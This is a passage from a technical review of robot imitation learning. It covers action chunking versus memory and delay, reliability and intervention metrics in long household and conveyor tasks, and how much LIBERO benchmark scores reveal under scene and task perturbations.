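Their theorem generalizes this. If the dynamics are stable without control, and the policy would stabilize the dynamics that its plans imply, then executing chunks above a certain length keeps the error of the whole rollout within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, for any *T*. The required length is short because it grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The theorem doesn't cover policies that predict a long chunk but execute only its first action.

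Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task. To rule out the other usual explanations, they trained a deterministic expert network that acted only on the current state and used it to generate 100 demonstrations. The imitators also received the full state. Executing slightly longer action chunks still raised success sharply, while the length of the *predicted* chunk made little lasting difference.

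Executing actions in chunks requires a stable system. Robot arms are usually stable because low-level controllers pull the joints towards each commanded position. On HalfCheetah, an unstable simulated running robot, chunks made performance much worse. Adding noise during data collection worked there instead. The robot executes the expert's action plus random noise, while the dataset records the action without the noise, so the recordings show how to return from small deviations. Policies trained on a mix of these recordings and undisturbed demonstrations performed about as well as those trained with DAgger, and required no rounds of correction.

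Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunks help a policy imitate people mainly by making up for its short memory. Suppose a demonstrator always pauses for a second above the cup before grasping it. At ten images a second, the pause produces ten nearly identical images. A policy that receives only the last two cannot tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end, so it may hover until time runs out. A policy that executes a long chunk can carry out the pause and the grasp without choosing again in the middle.

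They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg onto a table, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, inserting a gear, and doing four chores in a kitchen. Each policy received two images of history and predicted 15 actions, of which it executed between 1 and 15. The team ran 500 rollouts per setting and changed only the demonstrator. With human demonstrations, success peaked at an intermediate number of executed actions on every task. With automated experts that acted only on what the policy could also observe, success was highest when the policy executed one action and fell almost steadily as it executed more. When the team added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the automated table-leg expert, success again peaked at an intermediate number.

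Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error on the table-leg task. If compounding error were the main reason action chunks help, more data or more corrections should have made short execution the best choice. Increasing the dataset from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations changed the best execution length only slightly. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections per round, changed it slightly for the policy imitating the simple expert and not noticeably for the one imitating the expert with pauses. A single annotator went through 1,500 failed episodes for that test. With only 100 demonstrations, though, even the policy imitating the simple expert did best when it executed four actions at a time.

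This exception explains much of the disagreement between the two papers, since Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues suggest this explanation and a second one. Zhang and colleagues' expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and discarding its failures could have made the remaining data depend on history after all. Zhang and colleagues accept that chunks can prevent stalling after pauses. The fairest reading is that chunks limit compounding error when data are scarce, and that memory matters more once there are a few hundred demonstrations. The evidence for the second claim comes mostly from one task.

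If short memory is the problem, a longer memory should make chunks unnecessary. On the table-leg task with 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with pauses, policies that saw 12 to 20 images of history and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2%. The best policy that saw two images executed six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. Zeng and colleagues also trained a two-armed robot to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle and to slide a paper slip into a barely larger bag. They used more than 500 human demonstrations for each task and ran 20 rollouts per setting.

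| Images of history | Pill: 2 actions executed | Pill: 4 | Pill: 8 | Bag: 2 actions executed | Bag: 4 | Bag: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The best long-memory setting beats the best short-memory one by three rollouts out of 20 on the pill task and by one on the bag task, which is too little to show that it is better. There is more convincing evidence that the best number of actions to execute depends on memory length. With two images, executing eight actions works best on both tasks, while with eight images, executing two works best. With 12 images, the results at short execution are worse again, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that a longer history requires.

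Action chunking makes a policy decide less often and act on older observations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects with a *delayed policy*, which decides at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, an ordinary one-step policy succeeded in 68.9% of rollouts, a chunked one in 89.2% and a delayed one in 94.0%, so fewer decisions cannot explain the gain there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older state is closer to the training data because it has had less time to accumulate error. They proved the same upper bound on compounding error for delayed and chunked policies when the dynamics are smooth.

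Delay does not fully explain the advantage of chunking either. On Tool Hang, the one-step policy reached 28.0%, the delayed one 51.6% and the chunked one 75.2%. Choosing a random delay at each step raised the result to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also works like an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose separate errors partly cancel, because it learns to predict each action from many different past images. Random delays also matched or beat chunks on three real-arm tasks, with 50 rollouts per method. However, delayed policies could not match chunked ones at 50 to 60 actions a second, which is about the rate at which many current robots run.

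One of their findings fits poorly with Zeng and colleagues' account. Across the LIBERO-90 tasks, the benefit of chunks had little to do with how strongly the demonstrators' actions depended on history. Chunks helped a lot even on some tasks where a one-step policy predicted the demonstrations about as accurately as a delayed one. But LIBERO has only 50 demonstrations per task, so this finding too may hold only for small datasets.

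### The cost in reaction time

Executing a chunk without new images is called *open-loop* execution, and leading policies do it for half a second to a second at a time. In Zeng and colleagues' real tasks, the robot took ten actions a second, so decisions were 0.8 seconds apart when it executed eight actions at a time and 0.2 seconds apart when it executed two. If a cup starts sliding at 20 centimetres a second just after the policy receives an image, it travels 16 centimetres before the next decision with eight actions and 4 centimetres with two.

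The delay matters even when nothing in the scene moves on its own. With long chunks, most failures on the table-leg task came from missing the socket or from the table top sliding away during screwing. Both failures became rare when the policy could correct its aim after every action or two. The pill task requires the robot to stop tilting the bottle as soon as one pill has dropped, and a 0.8-second delay is long enough for a second pill to fall.

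Delayed policies have a similar weakness, although they make a new decision at every step. Lazzati and colleagues' real robot arm took 15 actions a second with a fixed delay of five steps, so each action relied on an image at least a third of a second old. Of these remedies, only a longer memory lets the policy use the newest image as well as the old ones.

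## Reliability over long tasks and long hours of operation

A robot clearing a kitchen counter must complete many subtasks in a row, and one in daily use must keep doing so for hours without anyone resetting the scene. Small errors can ruin a single movement, and even a robot whose movements nearly always succeed can be unreliable over a whole job.

### The product rule

Suppose the robot has to put ten things in the sink and succeeds with each 95% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the *product rule* gives the chance that all ten succeed as 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

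In theory, retries can greatly improve reliability. Suppose a monitor detects every failure, and the robot then gets one more attempt, which also succeeds 95% of the time regardless of why the first failed. A subtask now fails only if both attempts fail, with a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. The chance of finishing all ten subtasks rises to 0.9975<sup>10</sup>, or about 97.5%.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing all ten subtasks |
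|---|---|
| No retries | 60% |
| One independent retry, every failure detected | 97.5% |
| One independent retry, 60% of failures detected | 80% |
| Unlimited retries, but half of the failures have a cause that persists | 78% |

The 60% detection rate comes from the invented monitor in the first section, at its higher threshold. In the last row, 2.5% of subtasks fail no matter how many times the robot tries, so the limit is 0.975<sup>10</sup>. None of the rows includes false alarms, which also become more likely over a long task.

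The product rule can also be too pessimistic. Suppose each of ten cups misses the sink in 5% of rollouts. If all the misses happen in the same rollouts, perhaps those with bad lighting, 95% of rollouts succeed completely. If no rollout has more than one miss, only 50% do. The ten success rates are the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot use them alone to work out how often the whole job will succeed.

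### When one step affects the next

The exact rule multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second does *given that the first did*, and so on. The shortcut replaces these conditional chances with success rates measured separately, usually from a tidy starting scene. This goes wrong when a successful step leaves the robot badly placed for a later one. For example, a robot can successfully pick up one item with each hand and then have no free hand to open the fridge. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of how its policy gets stuck after skipping a step.

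Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested robot skills separately and then in sequence. They trained versions of π0.5 for individual skills, such as moving to an object, picking it up or opening a door. The skills worked in 90 of 104 tests when each started from a clean scene taken from a demonstration. The researchers then chained the skills on ten simulated household tasks, with a vision-language model checking the camera images to decide when to move on or try again. On average, the robot completed only 19.5% of the planned steps.

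Results on the three tasks with 12-step plans were worse than the product rule predicts. If every step had an 87% chance of success and the robot stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 44% of a 12-step plan on average. The robot averaged 22%, 8% and 0% on these tasks, even though it could retry. The comparison is rough because each task had only three rollouts and the tasks use different mixes of skills. In addition, a single person scored progress from videos and gave no credit for valid alternative plans. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by chance alone.

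Some of the failures came from steps that looked complete. A robot could open a door and lose sight of the object it needed next, or drive to where it could see a can but not reach it. Rui and colleagues introduced a stricter check that counted a drive as finished only when the target was within arm's reach. This exposed 12 more cases in which the robot was not ready for the next skill, and it fixed the task of turning on a radio. But the most common problem was still that a skill could not cope with the untidy scene left by earlier skills, and used up its allotted steps trying.

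### When a retry fails for the same reason

Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) report in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that their policy sometimes closed the gripper without grasping anything. The demonstrations had almost no examples of a person reopening the gripper after a missed grasp, so the policy usually kept it closed and could not pick anything up, however many times it tried. They added a handwritten rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where no demonstrator had closed it. On selected tasks where failed grasps were common, the rule roughly doubled the success rate.

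Outside help can run into the same problem. In 2026, Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra take over when their policy stopped making progress, then returned control to the policy. On two tasks, attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors, all eight rollouts scored zero. Each time, the policy regained control but could not do the precise step.

Other retries do look independent of the failure before them. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot repeatedly placed a cube on a tray. An attempt straight after a failed one succeeded 62% of the time, the same as attempts overall, though the sample was small. Most failures left the cube lying beside the tray, a much milder setback than a jammed gripper or a broken cup. Testers therefore have to measure retry success for each kind of failure rather than infer it from the first-attempt success rate.

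### Choosing actions for the whole sequence

If one step can spoil a later one, a planner can try to choose each action based on how it affects the rest of the task. Agia's thesis includes two such methods from 2023, STAP ("sequencing task-agnostic policies") and Text2Motion. Both estimate the chance that a whole sequence succeeds and look for the actions that maximize it.

STAP starts from skills such as picking, placing, pulling and pushing, each trained separately. Every skill comes with a *Q-function*, which here estimates the chance that the skill succeeds from a given state with given settings, such as where to grip. A second learned model predicts the state that the skill will leave behind. To plan, STAP:

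1. proposes settings for every skill in the sequence;
2. predicts the state after each skill and estimates the next skill's chance of success from there;
3. multiplies the estimates to score the whole sequence;
4. samples new settings near the best ones and repeats.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup and put it in a rack. Gripping the rim works 98% of the time, but the gripper then gets in the way at the rack, so placing the cup works only 50% of the time. Gripping the handle works 92% of the time, and placing the cup then works 90% of the time. A robot that optimizes one step at a time would grip the rim and complete both steps 49% of the time. With STAP, the robot would grip the handle and complete both steps 83% of the time.

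Each estimate in the product of Q-functions uses the state predicted after the previous step, so the steps need not be independent of the scene. The product still misses causes of failure that the predicted state leaves out, such as a worn joint. In Agia's tests, the product approximated the success of the whole task, and skills that had never been trained together could solve long tasks.

Text2Motion adds a language model, which turns a written request into a goal and proposes sequences of skills. STAP's calculation then tests whether each sequence is physically feasible. If none is, the planner builds a sequence one step at a time, choosing each skill by the language model's rating of its usefulness and its estimated chance of success. It also rejects skills in states unlike their training data, where the success estimates are unreliable. In the 2023 experiments, Text2Motion solved 82%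 of a set of tabletop problems, compared with 13% for earlier planners based on language models. Those problems used a small library of short skills, and neither result shows how well the approach would work in a full kitchen with a current VLA model.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest on long household tasks in simulation. A wheeled robot with two arms has to find objects in different rooms, carry them, open appliances and sometimes cook. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by the team that came second in 2026, compares the two editions so far.

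| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Average human time per task | 6.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Time limit | 2 times the human average | 1.5 times the human average |
| Winner's full-task success on hidden tests | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Winner's Q-score on hidden tests | 0.260 | 0.683 |

The *Q-score* is the share of a task's goal conditions that the robot meets, so it gives partial credit. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks teams by Q-score because partial credit better distinguishes between policies that rarely finish a task.

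The rise in full success from 12.4% to 48.2% reflects both better policies and different tasks. On the 50 tasks that appeared in both years, He and colleagues' policy fully succeeded in 38.1% of rollouts on the public test scenes, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, which had more time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better policies.

An average success rate near 40% can hide large differences between tasks. Over three rounds of ten rollouts per task, He and colleagues' robot picked up trash successfully all 30 times and never succeeded in cleaning a trumpet. Partial credit can also hide how a task fails. The robot averaged a Q-score of 0.71 on sorting vegetables and 0.67 on turning on a radio, yet it finished the sorting task once in 30 rollouts and the radio task 20 times. When sorting vegetables, it nearly always completed most of the task but left something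 undone.

He and colleagues also picked the best result for each test scene from all their past evaluations, which used various configurations. This raised full success from 40.9% to 79.5%. Evidently, the policy can complete many scenes in one run that it fails in another. Every run began with a fresh scene and they chose the best one afterwards, so 79.5% is not an estimate of what retries would achieve. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid this kind of selection and require one rollout per test scene from a single evaluation run.

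Larchenko and colleagues published the most detailed breakdown of failures. It covers their own policies, which won in 2025 and formed the core of the entry that came ninth in 2026, so it may not describe the newest winner. In 2025 they labelled failures on 15 of the 50 tasks and attributed about a third to dexterity, meaning the robot could not reliably pick things up or release them. Other common failures were doing steps in the wrong order, stopping early, and behaving confusedly in unfamiliar states.

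They compared both years' policies on ten shared tasks, and the full success rate rose from 20% to 36%. If a failure had several causes, they split it equally among those causes.

| Cause | Failures in 2025 | Failures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | 29.8 | 32.2 |
| Wrong order of steps | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

Part of the improvement in ordering probably came from cleaning the data. Some 2025 demonstrations continued after the task was complete, and training on these idle endings often led the policy to stop too soon. Dexterity failures did not fall, even though Larchenko and colleagues saw the newer policy recover better from dropped objects. They attribute this to fewer rollouts ending early, so that more reach the difficult grasps. A breakdown like this shows what stopped the robot first, so fixing one cause can make another look worse.

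General-purpose language models also do well here, but slowly. Larchenko and colleagues let Astra practise 27 tasks on training scenes, then gave it control of the robot for 14 of them in the test. Its average Q-score on those 14 was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their learned policy. The simulation paused whenever Astra was computing, which a real environment would not do, and a typical rollout took about 17 times longer than the simulated events.

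### Running for hours

Most benchmark rollouts begin with a prepared scene. In continuous operation, the robot starts each task with the scene as the last task left it, so small changes can accumulate.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence describe the best-known long run in *π\*0.6*. They trained a VLA model on demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from people who took over when it made mistakes. They report that it made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In separate, scored tests, a double espresso counted as a success only if the robot made it within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. The time limit was also 200 seconds for folding a T-shirt, and 600 seconds for assembling a box.

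Amin and colleagues give the duration of the long runs but not how many drinks the robot made, how many it spoiled or how often somebody stepped in. "Thirteen hours straight" could describe a robot that never needed help, or one that occasionally ruined a drink and carried on. The run shows that the system can keep working for a whole day, but readers cannot calculate an average time between failures from the duration alone.

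*Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, describes shorter but better documented runs in which a humanoid robot takes objects from two bins and drops them into boxes on a moving conveyor. Each policy ran for an hour. An *intervention* was any event that needed outside help, either because the robot exceeded the cycle time limit or because the operator aborted the attempt, for example with the emergency stop.

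| Policy | Cycles completed in the hour | Average time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary demonstrations | 19 | 46 seconds | 19.6% |
| π0.5, play and continuous demonstrations | 79 | 95 seconds | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137 seconds | 82.7% |

Even the best policy needed help about 26 times in the hour. The two versions of π0.5 show how much the training data matters. The first learned only from ordinary demonstrations, which stop as soon as the task succeeds. The second also learned from unstructured play and from recordings in which a person repeats the task without resetting the scene, and its success rate was more than three times as high.

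The protocol also made the hour somewhat easier than unattended work. Staff shuffled the objects in the bins after five interventions in a row. They refilled the bins if these were less than 10% full and the robot had failed three times in a row. An hour is too short to reveal much about wear or overheating. The 137 seconds can't be compared with the 13 hours, because the 137 seconds is an average gap between counted events and the 13 hours is the length of a run.

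### Measures that rank policies differently

The *mean time between interventions* is the length of a run divided by the number of interventions. Interventions per hour is the inverse, so one intervention every 72 seconds means 50 per hour. Unlike the success rate, both measures depend on how fast the robot works. In simulation, *Habilis-β* compares a slower version of its policy with one trained on demonstrations whose less delicate movements had been sped up. The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the reported averages over three tasks.

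| | Slower version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 76.8% | **78.5%** |
| Tasks completed per hour | 250.5 | **572.6** |
| Mean time between interventions | **72.4 seconds** | 39.2 seconds |
| Interventions per hour | **50** | 92 |
| Interventions per 100 completed tasks | 20 | **16** |

The faster version is slightly more likely to succeed at any given task, but it attempts so many more tasks that it also fails more often per hour. A supervisor who has to walk over to the robot after each failure would prefer the slower version, but a warehouse that needs a fixed number of parcels packed would have to help the faster one fewer times in total.

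Success rate and partial progress can also rank policies differently. On the public scenes of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the team SimpleAI Robot fully completed 14.0% of its rollouts, against 11.2% for the eventual winner, but its Q-score, which gives credit for partial progress, was 0.194, against 0.261. The winner got further on the tasks it did not finish. Such progress is useful if a person can finish the job, for example by putting away the last two plates, but it has no value for a task like attaching a camera to a tripod.

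Time between failures differs from time between interventions, because robots sometimes fix their own mistakes. A robot running Larchenko and colleagues' 2026 policy dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on, so one grasp failed but nobody needed to intervene. A nervous operator may also step in when nothing has gone wrong. Reports therefore need to state which events they count and who decides whether an event qualifies.

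Counting interventions also leaves out how long they last. *UniIntervene* (2026) instead defines the intervention rate as the share of the robot's steps that a person controls. One six-minute takeover in an hour gives a rate of 10%, while 30 two-second takeovers give a rate under 2%, even though the supervisor has to step in far more often.

Averages can also mislead when interventions cluster. In one of the two conditions that *Practice Is Not Free* compares, people intervened five times in one session and once in the other, so the average of three per session describes neither.

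## What a high score on a manipulation benchmark shows

The policy that won the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge left more than half of its rollouts unfinished. On LIBERO, the benchmark that papers on VLA models report most often, the leading policies now fail only one or two rollouts in a hundred. A policy can score this high on LIBERO with less ability than most readers would assume.

### How LIBERO works

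Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built the benchmark to study how a robot that learns one task after another can reuse old skills without losing them. It has 130 simulated tasks, of which most current papers use 40, in four suites of ten:

- *Spatial*: put a bowl on a plate, when an identical second bowl stands somewhere else in the scene.
- *Object*: put a particular object, such as the ketchup, in a basket.
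- *Goal*: do one of ten things in the same scene, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove.
- *Long*: complete several steps, such as turning on the stove and putting a moka pot on it.

Human experts recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by steering the simulated arm. After training on these, the policy attempts the same 40 tasks. *NF-VLA* (2026) describes the usual protocol, in which the policy attempts each task once from each of 50 stored starting states, for 2,000 rollouts in all.

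One of Liu and colleagues' examples is "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The scene file places the bowl somewhere within a 5-centimetre square and the cabinet within a 2-centimetre square, and neither is ever rotated. The rollout ends in success as soon as the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test uses the same instruction, objects, scenery and goal as training, and that the differences in starting position are almost too small to see.

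*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on LIBERO and *NF-VLA* reports 98.35%, a difference of 13 rollouts out of 2,000. π0.5 scores about 97%. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort. On RoboDojo, however, Astra scores well above π0.5.

### From a score to a competent robot

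To conclude from a score of 99% that a robot is competent, one has to assume that:

1. the test differs enough from the training data that a policy cannot pass by repeating what it has learned;
2. passing requires the policy to use the camera images and the instruction;
3. the tasks resemble what the robot will do in use;
4. the success rule captures what matters to the people who rely on the robot.

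LIBERO's design is evidence against the first assumption, but it doesn't show how much the similarity matters. A policy might perform just as well under larger differences that the test omits.

### Changing the scene

LIBERO-Plus tests this with 10,030 variants of the 40 tasks, covering the seven kinds of shift described earlier. The table gives success rates in percent for models trained only on ordinary demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts action chunks, and UniVLA is another VLA model.

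| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | UniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered LIBERO | 76.5 | 97.1 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 13.8 |
| Starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 38.7 | 46.2 | 6.0 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 79.5 | 70.5 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 76.8 | 69.0 | 85.0 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 49.9 | 21.2 | 79.0 |
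| Object layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 69.9 | 31.9 | 68.9 |
| All variants | 15.6 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 42.9 | 53.6 |

Four of these five policies score within three points of each other on LIBERO but differ by up to 27 points on the variants. The wrist camera makes almost no difference to OpenVLA-OFT's ordinary score. When the outside camera moves, however, having the wrist camera raises the score from 10% to 56%, because the wrist view stays as it was in training.

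The drops are somewhat larger than a random sample of changes would produce, because *LIBERO-Plus* started from 14,000 candidate variants and discarded those that all or most of the tested models could solve. Some of the changes are also large, with the camera up to twice as far away as in training.

Zhou and colleagues made fewer kinds of change but included some that require different movements. They ran 50 rollouts per task, and the table averages their results over the four suites.

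| | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered LIBERO | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Objects with a new colour, texture or size | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Reworded instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Different surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Objects in different places | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0% | 0% | 1% |

π0 scored 69% on layout changes in LIBERO-Plus, many of which only add distracting objects, but 0% in LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects to new regions of the table. OpenVLA's scores on the unaltered tasks also differ (76.5% and 97%), probably because the teams tested different fine-tuned versions.

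### Whether the policy uses its images and its instruction

The models that *LIBERO-Plus* tested do use the images, since they scored almost zero when every camera was blacked out. Three of them still scored between 43% and 67% with only the outside camera blacked out.

A policy's benchmark score can depend little on the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. Zhou and colleagues replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, and the policy still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they swapped the salad dressing for a can of soup, the policy moved the soup. In another test, the arm made nearly the same movement when the target object was missing.

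Zhou and colleagues conclude that policies memorize movements instead of understanding tasks. But a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), says that such observations do not by themselves establish memorization as the cause. The observations are single examples, and in the Object suite the scene often reveals the task, so a policy can succeed there without learning to read the instruction.

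Naming a different object is a better test of language ability. *LIBERO-Plus* changed both the instruction and the goal from one object to another in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object. The last row of the table from LIBERO-PRO shows the same result on all four suites. A high score on reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence of language ability, because a policy that ignores the wording also scores high.

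### MINERVA

Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026), in *MINERVA*, asked how small a policy can be and still pass LIBERO. Their policies process the two camera views with a small image network trained from scratch, and identify the task by a number from 1 to 40 instead of using a language encoder. The smallest version that still did well has 0.54 million parameters; π0.5 has about 7,700 times as many.

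| | 0.54 million parameters | 0.99 million | 4.89 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 95.05% | 96.75% | 97.15% |
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 46.7% | 46.0% | 55.7% |
| Changed camera | 11.5% | 18.5% | 34.6% |
| Changed background | 9.3% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| Changed lighting | 1.1% | 2.2% | 6.5% |

A policy that cannot process language and fails almost every time the lighting changes can score about 95% on LIBERO. The overall LIBERO-Plus figures make it look better than it is, because rewording an instruction cannot affect a policy that receives only a number. With that advantage, the smallest version scores slightly above UniVLA's 42.9%, although Sendai and colleagues tested only a sample of the LIBERO-Plus variants.

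They also tested how the 0.99-million-parameter policy uses the task number. When they gave each task the number of another task in its suite, without retraining the policy, success fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. When they gave every task the number of the first task in its suite, the policy succeeded in about one rollout in ten on Spatial, Goal and Long, as expected if it performed the first task every time. It did better on Object, where the scenes are easier to tell apart. These results suggest that the instruction on LIBERO works mainly as a label that selects one of 40 learned tasks, and that the policy may not need the label where the images already identify the task.

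This does not prove that large models pass LIBERO in the same way. π0.5 scores 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus, so it has clearly learned something that MINERVA has not. But nobody could infer that difference from their LIBERO scores, which are less than three points apart.

### Tasks and success rules

Liu and colleagues derived their instructions from a large collection of videos of everyday activities, so the tasks sound like things people want done. The main difference from a real kitchen is that nothing in the scene moves unless the robot moves it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds 20 kinds of change during the rollout, such as moving the target object, blocking the view or delaying the images. Across 17 policies and eight tasks, these changes lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points, and the least affected policy lost 16.7.

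Tests that introduce a change before the task starts do not predict well how a policy will perform when the same kind of change happens during the task. LingBot-VA, a policy that also predicts how the scene will develop, succeeded in 56.7% of rollouts when the target location for an object moved before the task and in 29.2% when it moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of rollouts when the change came before the task and in 60.8% when it came during the task.

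A new kitchen also changes several things at once. *LIBERO-Plus* tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 rollouts per pair, and the combined effect was consistently worse than multiplying the two separate effects would predict. For example, if moving the camera alone leaves 60% of the original successes and new lighting alone leaves 90%, multiplying gives 54% for both together, and the true share would be lower. Even a policy's results on each separate change therefore overstate how well it would do in a new home.

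The success rule checks only the final arrangement, so a LIBERO score is no evidence of safety. In the drawer task, the rule covers the drawer and the bowl but not the plate on the same table. A robot would succeed even if it swept the plate onto the floor or slammed the bowl into the drawer. The simulation stops when the conditions hold, so nothing the arm does afterwards counts either.

### What such a benchmark is good for

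LIBERO takes little compute, and anyone can repeat its tests from the same stored starting states. Sendai and colleagues trained each policy in about two hours on one graphics processor, so they could compare dozens of designs. Predicting 8 actions at a time instead of 16 lowered the score by 3.2 points on average over three training runs, mostly because of the Goal suite. Predicting 32 lowered it by 2.2 points, mostly because of Long. Such a comparison takes thousands of rollouts, which would be impractical on real arms. The next section covers how well simulated results agree with real ones.

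The benchmark can also show that a new method has not damaged a policy's existing skills. *APT* (2026) acknowledges that LIBERO mainly measures performance on familiar tasks, and reports a score of 96.1% only as evidence that the policy kept its basic skills when its language ability improved. If a robot will do the same few tasks at the same bench for years, a test on those tasks measures much of what the buyer needs, but it may not show how the robot will perform when the lighting eventually changes.

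A difference between two scores is meaningful only if it is larger than the random variation between runs. When Sendai and colleagues trained one design three times with different random seeds, its score ranged from 94.60% to 96.75%. In a single run, one training method scored 1.7 points worse than another, but over three runs it scored 0.3 points better. Most differences among the current top scores are smaller than this variation, and Sendai and colleagues doubt that gains above about 97% measure the abilities that justify large models.

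Larger differences in score can also mislead. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a policy called FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 on the unaltered tasks (97.8% to 93.3%) but lower when conditions changed during the rollout (70.1% to 73.8%).

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer models have closed much of the gap when only the appearance of the scene, the wording of the instructions or the starting conditions change. None of the policies in this table trained on LIBERO-Plus variants.

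| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 27.5 |
| ABot-M0, in *RoboSeed* | 96.75% | 80.0% | 16.7 |
| *MachEmbodied-U0* | 99.0% | 82.5% | 16.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | 11.2 |

π0.5 drops the least, and its varied training data probably helped. Progress has been uneven. *StellaVLA* (2026) reaches 85.1% by giving the policy a structured demonstration as part of its input, while *Leap-VLA* (2026), from three months later, reaches 69.2%. Good averages still hide weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall but only 60.9% when the camera moves.

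Each variant gets a single rollout, so these scores don't show whether a policy would solve the same variant twice. *Flex-π* (2026) found that the released test code adds labels for the camera position and starting pose to instructions that should have stayed the same. Results from the original and corrected code are therefore not strictly comparable.

π0.5 still fails when the task itself changes, scoring 0.75% on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks in familiar scenes. Tang and colleagues got a very different result with a general-purpose reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. They trained it in simulation without demonstrations, rewarding it only when it completed a task. The model reasons in text about the images and the instruction before each movement.

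| | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects in swapped places | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

The policy with the lower LIBERO score is far better at doing what it is asked. Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 figures from other papers, but a difference of 57 points is too large for that to matter much. Their model gives up speed for flexibility, taking about four seconds to reason about each movement on a fast processor. It also does worse than π0.5 when only the wording of the instruction or the look of the objects changes. The same LIBERO score can therefore mean different things for a policy that copied demonstrations of the test tasks and for one that worked them out by trial and error.

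### Training for the perturbed test

Developers can train for a perturbed benchmark just as they can for the original. *LIBERO-Plus* comes with more than 20,000 training recordings, generated by the same software as its tests but with different settings. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on them raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. The recordings included changed cameras but no changed starting poses. Success with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

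The improvement did not carry over to a different set of changes. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, when a change was in place from the start, the version trained on LIBERO-Plus data scored 59.2% and the version trained without it scored 59.3%. In the category that includes camera changes, the version trained on LIBERO-Plus data scored lower, at 45.0% against 49.7%. It had apparently learned to handle the kinds of camera change in LIBERO-Plus but had learned little about camera changes in general.

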